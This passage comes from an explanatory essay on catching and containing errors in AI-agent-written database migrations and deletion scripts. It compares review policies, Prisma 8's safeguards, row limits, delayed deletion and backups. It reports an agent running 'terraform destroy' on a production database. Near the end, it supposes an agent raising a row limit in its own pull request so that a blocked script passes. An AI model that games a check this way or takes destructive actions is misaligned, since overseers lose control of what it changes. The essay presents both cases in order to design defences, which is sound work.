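Others would have people review a statement of what the code should do rather than the code itself. Ankit Jain argues in *How to Kill the Code Review* that people couldn't keep up with reviews even when humans wrote all the code, so they skimmed changes and rubber-stamped them. In a 2026 talk of the same name, Jain proposes that teams preserve the decisions behind a change, turn recurring review comments into automated checks, and compare the evidence with the original intent. Looney takes a similar view in *Code Review (As We Know It) Must Die* but keeps approval by a second person, who reviews the intent and design and relies on agents and tests to check the individual lines.

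Jain, who runs the developer tools company Aviator, has since qualified the argument. In *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong*, Jain accepts skipping traditional review only when a team has replaced it with something better earlier in the process, and adds that the tools and organisations aren't ready. On a Linux developers' social network, Corbet mocked the idea that good specifications make code review unnecessary. Lars Marowsky-Brée replied that skipping review would require AI to translate specifications into code reliably and completely.

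SAM's migration supports that objection. Its specification, to add two columns to a table, was harmless and a reviewer could reasonably have approved it, but the script emptied other tables. In the inactive-accounts example, by contrast, the gap is in the request itself, so reviewing the specification might expose it. A team would need to review both the specification and the script to have a good chance of catching both errors.

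A stricter policy requires approval from a senior engineer, as in Amazon's disputed sign-off rule. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' collection wants changes to security, authentication and core data structures to be "written by a human and reviewed by a lead engineer". Senior engineers have had more time to learn facts that aren't in the files, such as how some customers sign in.

But senior reviewers are also scarce. If a team has twelve engineers, three of them senior, and each can review for an hour a day, counting only senior approvals would cut the available reviewing time from twelve hours a day to three. He et al. cite earlier research in which AI-generated output concentrated maintenance work on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. A senior reviewer with a long queue may end up giving silent approvals like everyone else.

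Teams can save some review time by asking more of whoever submits the change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The practitioners were willing to review AI-authored changes that had a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would take responsibility after the merge. The paper also cites a count of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, which found that 118 had policies on AI contributions and that 74% of those policies required human involvement.

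The remaining option is to spend human attention mainly on risky changes. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), Osmani wants authors to provide evidence that their code works, so that people can review it for risk, intent and accountability. Osmani's later *Agentic Code Review* (2026) adds that a solo developer with no users and a team with a ten-year-old application need different approaches. Yang and colleagues recommend scaling both human and AI review to the complexity of the change. Agarwal and colleagues argue that doing so can shorten waiting times, whereas sending every change to a person lengthens them.

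This works only if the team can recognise a risky change. If the team sorted changes by their descriptions, SAM's migration would look routine. Sorting by the commands in the script would work better, because they would show that the script deleted a table. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

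Risk-based review is easier to defend for deletion scripts than for software in general, because a team probably has few of them. Suppose 30 of the 1,200 changes in the earlier example delete data. Spending an hour on each would use 30 of the 100 available hours and leave an average of 3.6 minutes for each of the others, instead of 5. The team would give much more attention to the changes it can't undo and slightly less to the rest, most of which it can.

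## Which pipeline designs limit the damage when review misses the error?

Even an hour of careful review will sometimes fail to expose a flawed deletion script. The harm then depends on how much the script can destroy and whether the team can get the data back. The formula for escaped errors leaves this out, but multiplying its result by the harm per error brings it in:

expected harm = escaped errors × average harm per escaped error

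Tests, scanners and reviewers reduce the number of errors that escape, but only by catching flaws they can detect. Other controls reduce the average harm by limiting what any one script can do, and they work even if nobody notices the flaw.

Atlas' *Policy as Code* (2026) describes a typical detection-based design. Atlas makes software for managing database changes, and its pipeline checks flag migrations that would destroy data, such as one that drops a column. A team can then block the migration or hold it for a decision. But a check for changes to a database's structure would let the inactive-accounts script through, because the script deletes rows without changing the structure.

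### Controls that cap the harm

Even if the agent has no production credentials, the pipeline does, but each job's credentials can be limited to what it needs. A job that adds columns doesn't need permission to delete rows, and a job that deletes rows doesn't need permission to delete the whole database. PocketOS lost its data because a token meant for managing web addresses could also delete storage. Narrow credentials don't help when a job can do the damage with permissions it needs. The inactive-accounts job, for example, must be able to remove accounts, so it could still remove the wrong ones.

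A team can also restrict a job to a set of vetted operations. In Anthropic's deployment course, an agent that looks after an insurer's website can only release a version, check the site's health or roll back to the previous version. In production, a separate program must approve each release after a named manager has authorised it. If that program fails to run, the release doesn't happen. Rolling back needs no new approval, and Anthropic recommends rehearsing it more than any other step. For a database, a team might similarly provide an operation called "deactivate these accounts". The agent could still choose the wrong accounts, but it could only deactivate them.

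Deletion protection is a setting that makes a cloud provider refuse to delete a database until someone turns the setting off. It would block a command like `terraform destroy`, but it doesn't protect individual rows.

A limit on rows changed protects active customers if the pipeline checks it before any deletion takes effect. The pipeline can do this by grouping the deletions into a database transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all, and counting them before it commits the transaction. A script that exceeds the limit then deletes nothing. If the pipeline instead stops the script at the 50,000th row, the inactive-accounts script will already have removed about 37,500 active customers. A limit on each command is weaker still, because a script can delete 1,000 accounts at a time and repeat the command 160 times.

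Staged execution applies a change to a small part of the data, waits, and continues only if nothing seems wrong. With delayed deletion, a script only marks records as deleted. The application treats them as gone, and a separate job erases them after, say, 30 days. Until then, the team can restore them by removing the marks. This protects the data only if the script's credentials let it mark records but not erase anything.

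Backups are the last resort, and they help only if the script can't delete them. At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, a single request deleted the database along with its backups. A team can avoid this by keeping copies in a separate cloud account whose credentials the pipeline never holds. It should also practise restoring them, since an untested backup may be incomplete or unusable.

### What DataTalks.Club changed

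While AWS was still looking for a copy of his database, Grigorev began adding safeguards. The table lists each one with the failure it addresses.

| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Backups that Terraform doesn't manage, with further copies in separate storage | Deleting the database also deleted its nightly backups |
| A nightly test that restores the latest backup | He had relied on backups without fully testing a restore |
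| Deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS | One command could delete the database |
| Storage that keeps earlier versions of the backup files | Someone could delete the new copies too, though this hadn't happened |
| A shared state file, stored online | The file was on his old computer, so Terraform planned to create everything again |
| The agent no longer runs commands or writes files; he reads every plan and runs it himself | The agent ran `terraform destroy` |

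If these protections had been in place that evening, `terraform destroy` would probably have failed to delete the database but might still have removed the servers and the network. That would have been a much smaller loss, because Grigorev rebuilt the servers and network fairly quickly with Terraform, while he still didn't know whether the students' work was gone for good.

His restore test starts at about 3 a.m., when a small program builds a new database from that night's backup. This takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program then counts the rows in one table to confirm the database works, and shuts the database down so it costs only storage. The previous day's copy is then deleted, which leaves one recent copy that could replace production. The test shows that the backup can be restored, but it wouldn't reveal that another table had lost half its rows.

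Two of the changes have limits. Grigorev notes that a command can still switch off the deletion protection, so it prevents accidents only until someone, or an agent, decides to disable it. Reading every plan relies on him to catch errors, but he had read the destructive command that evening and found it logical.

### Prisma 8 as an example

Older versions of Prisma emptied the Wisp and Supabase databases. Prisma 8 is a rewrite that builds several limits into the migration tool. Madden, who leads its development, argues that removing dangerous commands works better than adding warnings. Madden describes what the design should prevent but gives no figures on what it has prevented. In *Is Prisma 8 Ready for Long-Lived Production Apps?* (September 2026), Madden called Prisma 8 a release candidate with gaps in the implementation and acknowledged that the company's paid hosting products would bias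 its priorities.

With Prisma 8, a developer or agent usually changes a database by editing a contract, a file that describes the tables and columns the application needs. The tool compares the old contract with the new one to work out the commands that will change the database. Prisma's *Rethinking database migrations* explains that the tool also computes a hash that identifies each version of the contract.

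#### An exact starting state

Each database stores the hash of the contract it matches, and each migration records its starting and ending hashes. If no chain of migrations leads from the database's hash to the desired one, the tool runs nothing. Madden says this stops a migration aimed at the wrong database.

It does so only if the two databases have different hashes. Staging and production often have the same contract and therefore the same hash. According to Prisma's *The migration graph*, a migration that only changes rows starts and ends at the same hash, so the check couldn't detect that someone had run it on production instead of staging. The check also reads only the stored hash, so if someone had altered the tables by hand, the tool wouldn't detect this until after running the migration's steps.

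#### Checks before and after each step

Prisma's *How migrations work* uses the example of adding a column called `phone`. The tool first checks whether a `phone` column of the right type already exists, and skips the step if it does. Otherwise it confirms that there is no `phone` column of any type, adds one, and checks that the result is right. If a check fails, the run stops. A failed run leaves no changes behind on PostgreSQL. On MongoDB, however, the steps that ran before the failure stay in place, according to Prisma's *db migrate*.

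These checks make it much safer to repeat a run that failed halfway, although some steps have no check afterwards and always run again. But the checks mostly confirm the database's structure, not its contents. SAM's migration added two columns and emptied several other tables. Those tables still had the right columns, so a comparison with the contract would have found nothing wrong. By default, Prisma 8 would add each column with one short command and avoid that accident, but migration authors can replace the generated steps with their own.

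#### A label for destructive steps

The tool gives each step one of four labels that other software can read. "Additive" steps add something, "widening" steps change the structure without losing data, "destructive" steps can lose data, and "data" steps change rows but not structure. A pipeline can use the labels to hold every destructive step for a person to review.

A step that deletes 160,000 accounts fits two of these descriptions, because it removes rows without changing the database's structure. Whoever writes a step directly in SQL chooses its label. If an agent labeled the deletion "data", a pipeline that held back only steps labeled "destructive" would run it.

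Prisma 8 can also check an application's queries at runtime. It can reject a deletion that has no condition, though that rule wouldn't stop the inactive-accounts script. It can also stop a query that exceeds a set number of rows, 10,000 in Madden's example. But Madden describes both rules as checks on an application's queries, not on migrations.

#### Approval for listed steps only

With Prisma's older `--accept-data-loss` option, users accepted in advance any data loss a command might cause. In Prisma 8, users who approve an update accept only the destructive steps the tool has listed, such as dropping a specific column.

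That approval applies to `db update`, which is mainly for development databases. The production command, `db migrate`, runs destructive steps without a confirmation prompt. Prisma's *Applying a migration* says that such steps should be caught during review, and that nobody reads the preview when a pipeline runs the command. The tool does prompt for confirmation of each destructive step earlier, when it writes the migration, but the agent may answer that prompt.

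Reviewers also have to read the right file. An author edits a migration as a small program, the tool generates a list of steps from it, and the pipeline runs only the list. The tool rejects a list that someone has edited by hand, but it can't yet check that the list still matches the program. If an agent changed the program without regenerating the list, a reviewer who read the program would approve different steps from the ones the pipeline ran.

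#### No reset command

Prisma 8 has no command that resets a database. It also has no shadow database, so nobody can enter the production address in the wrong setting, as happened at Wisp. Leaving these out is the strongest protection in the design because it doesn't depend on review. Madden writes that emptying a database would mean emptying the contract first, "in plain view of review", but concedes that no tool can stop a program with the database password from connecting directly. Madden has announced a service that would hold the password, run migrations on request and take a backup just before each one.

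#### What still gets through

Suppose an agent removes the column that links each account to an employer's login system while tidying up the contract. Nothing in the project's code reads the column, but a separate sign-in service does. The new contract is valid. The tool works out the correct command, labels it destructive, confirms the starting state, drops the column and checks that it has gone. Every check passes even though 120,000 customers can no longer sign in.

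Testing the migration first wouldn't necessarily help. *Ship risky schema changes without a shared staging database* (Neubauer and Datta, 2026) describes how Prisma's hosting service gives every branch its own database, where a destructive migration can run in full before it reaches production. But the service doesn't copy production data, and the column would disappear from the test database without any error. The design gives the reviewer a clear label and a short list of steps, which is better than a long script, but the reviewer still has to know what the column is for.

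### The account script under each control

The inactive-accounts script selects 160,000 accounts, 120,000 of them in use. The table shows what each control would do on its own if review had missed the flaw.

| Control | What happens | Active accounts erased |
|---|---|---|
| None | The script deletes every account it selected | 120,000 |
| Deletion protection on the database | No effect, because the database itself survives | 120,000 |
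| A limit of 50,000 rows, checked before the deletion takes effect | The script stops | 0 |
| A random first batch of 1% | The script deletes 1,600 accounts, then waits | About 1,200, if someone notices |
| A 30-day delay before erasure | The script locks out 120,000 active customers | 0, if someone notices in time |
| A first batch of 1% and a 30-day delay | The script locks out about 1,200 active customers | 0, if someone notices in time |

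The row limit works best here because the error is large. A correct script would delete 40,000 accounts and stay under the limit. A limit of 200,000 would have let the flawed script through, so the team has to base the limit on the number of deletions it expects, not on the script's own count.

Controls can also weaken each other. If the team runs the deletion in 100 batches of 1,600 accounts and applies the limit to each batch, the limit never takes effect. A limit on the running total would stop the script only after 31 batches had deleted 49,600 accounts, about 37,200 of them active. The pipeline should therefore compare the whole selection with the limit before the first batch starts.

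The choice of accounts in the first batch also matters. About three-quarters of a random batch would be active customers, as in the whole selection. If the script started with the lowest account numbers, and the company had introduced employer sign-in only recently, the first batch might contain no active customers and appear to have gone well. Atlassian's successful run on 30 sites was similarly misleading because the sites came from a different list.

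### Would anyone notice the first batch?

Large software operators routinely use staged releases. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. Software compares the two and withdraws the new version if it does worse. *Safe Velocity* (2020), a case study at Microsoft, describes a more careful form that runs a controlled experiment at each stage of a release.

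Published results are encouraging but limited. sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Deploy Safety* (2025), a summary of Slack's account, reports that Slack's own changes, particularly code releases, triggered 73% of the incidents that affected its customers. Slack set out to detect problems before a release reached 10% of its systems and to fix them automatically within ten minutes. It measured success by the hours customers were affected and saw "dramatic improvement" once it introduced automatic rollback, though the summary doesn't give a figure for the improvement.

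Canary releases for critical services at CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, prevented several dozen production bugs a month, according to the company's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. After some improvements, the canaries caught 82% more bad releases than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by 28%. That is about 42% more catches per canary release (1.82 ÷ 1.28). The company may simply have produced more bad releases that quarter, and the figures don't include those the canaries missed.

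Spotify's *42 percent rolled back* explains that the company measures every change that reaches users and removes those that don't improve the product. Many of the removed changes presumably worked as intended, so the 42% rollback rate isn't an error rate.

All of these results concern software releases, which are easier to undo than deletions. When a company withdraws a new version, its users return to the old one immediately, but withdrawing a deletion script doesn't restore the accounts it deleted. Even for a release, full recovery also depends on whether the old version can still work with the data that the new one has written, according to arc42's *Canary deployment*.

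The usual warning signs might not appear either. In Anthropic's example, the agent waits five minutes after a release and rolls back if more than 1% of requests to any part of the site end in a server error. A customer whose account no longer exists would probably get an ordinary message about an unknown user, which isn't a server error. The release would then pass the check, and the pipeline would start the next batch.

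To notice the problem, the team would have to count failed sign-ins to accounts the script had just removed. If a tenth of the 1,200 active customers in the first batch tried to sign in on a given day, about 120 would fail, when the expected number for accounts supposedly idle for two years is close to zero. Waiting one day would be enough to see this, but waiting five minutes might not be.

### Where the limits stop working

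Small errors can stay under every limit. Suppose a job puts the wrong tax code on 400 customer records each night. No run comes near the 50,000-row limit, but after a year the job has changed 146,000 records. Delayed deletion doesn't help, because the job overwrites values without deleting anything. The team can repair the records only if it has kept the old values, for example by having the script copy them to another table before changing them. A limit on each job's monthly total would catch some of these cases, though a correct job might also need to change that many records.

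Slow damage can also go unnoticed until every clean backup is gone. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers the wrong tax codes after 45, every backup it still has contains some of them. Even if an older copy survives, restoring the whole database would erase 45 days of orders. The team would have to merge the old tax codes into the current records and work out which customers had legitimately changed theirs in the meantime.

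Other effects occur outside the database. Deleting accounts might trigger an email telling customers that their accounts have closed and a message telling the payment company to cancel their subscriptions. Restoring the accounts doesn't recall either message. If the team uses delayed deletion, it should hold those messages until the delay ends, or at least consider them when deciding how carefully to review the script.

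The agent may also be able to change the limit if it is set in a file in the same project as the script. Suppose the limit is 50,000 rows and the pipeline rejects the script because it would affect 160,000. The agent could raise the limit to 200,000, explain that there were more inactive accounts than expected, and submit the new limit together with the script. It could do this without bad intent, just to complete its task.

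The obvious remedy is to keep the limits where the agent's pull request can't change them. Anthropic describes centrally managed settings that make the software ignore permissions set by a pipeline job. Prisma 8 can store rules in the database about how the database may change and which data is protected, and its migration commands follow those rules. But Prisma also tells users to run migrations from the database account that owns the tables that hold these rules, so a migration written in raw SQL may be able to rewrite them. A limit is more secure if the credentials used to run the script can't change it.

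### What people should still review

These controls let a team rank changes by how hard they would be to undo and spend most of its limited review time on the hardest.

| Change | How the team could undo it | Who or what should review it |
|---|---|---|
| Add an optional column | Drop the column | Automated checks and an AI reviewer |
| Mark accounts as deleted | Remove the marks within 30 days | A comparison of the count with the expected number |
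| Overwrite values | Restore the old values, if the script saved them | A person who confirms that it saves them |
| Erase accounts or drop a column | Restore from a backup | A person who knows how the company uses the data |
| Send instructions to another company | Often impossible | The same person, before anything is sent |
| Change a limit, a credential or a backup setting | Easy in itself, but later scripts may already have done harm | Someone other than the author of the script |

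A command's place in the table depends on its controls as well as the command itself. Deleting accounts belongs near the bottom if the script erases them and near the top if it only marks them as deleted.

The person requesting a deletion should write down its expected effect before anyone runs the script, even as a dry run. In the account example, that might be "about 40,000 accounts, and no more than 50,000". The upper figure then becomes the row limit. A reviewer who sees 160,000 first may find a reason to believe it, whereas one who has already committed to 40,000 has to explain the difference. The estimate must not come from the last-login field. A requester who has no idea how many accounts to expect has good reason to delay the deletion and find out.

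Changes to a pipeline's controls deserve close review even when they are one line long. Raising a row limit does no harm on the day the team merges it, so no test will fail, but the higher limit applies to every script that runs afterwards. A team can require a separate pull request and approver for such a change, so that reviewers don't overlook it in an urgent deletion.

Delayed deletion also makes better use of a reviewer's time, because it moves the irreversible step out of the agent's scripts. Each new script only marks accounts, and the same purge job erases them a month later. People can write that job themselves, spend days reviewing it and reuse it for years. They can also make it skip any account whose owner has tried to sign in by any route, including an employer's login system, since the script marked it.
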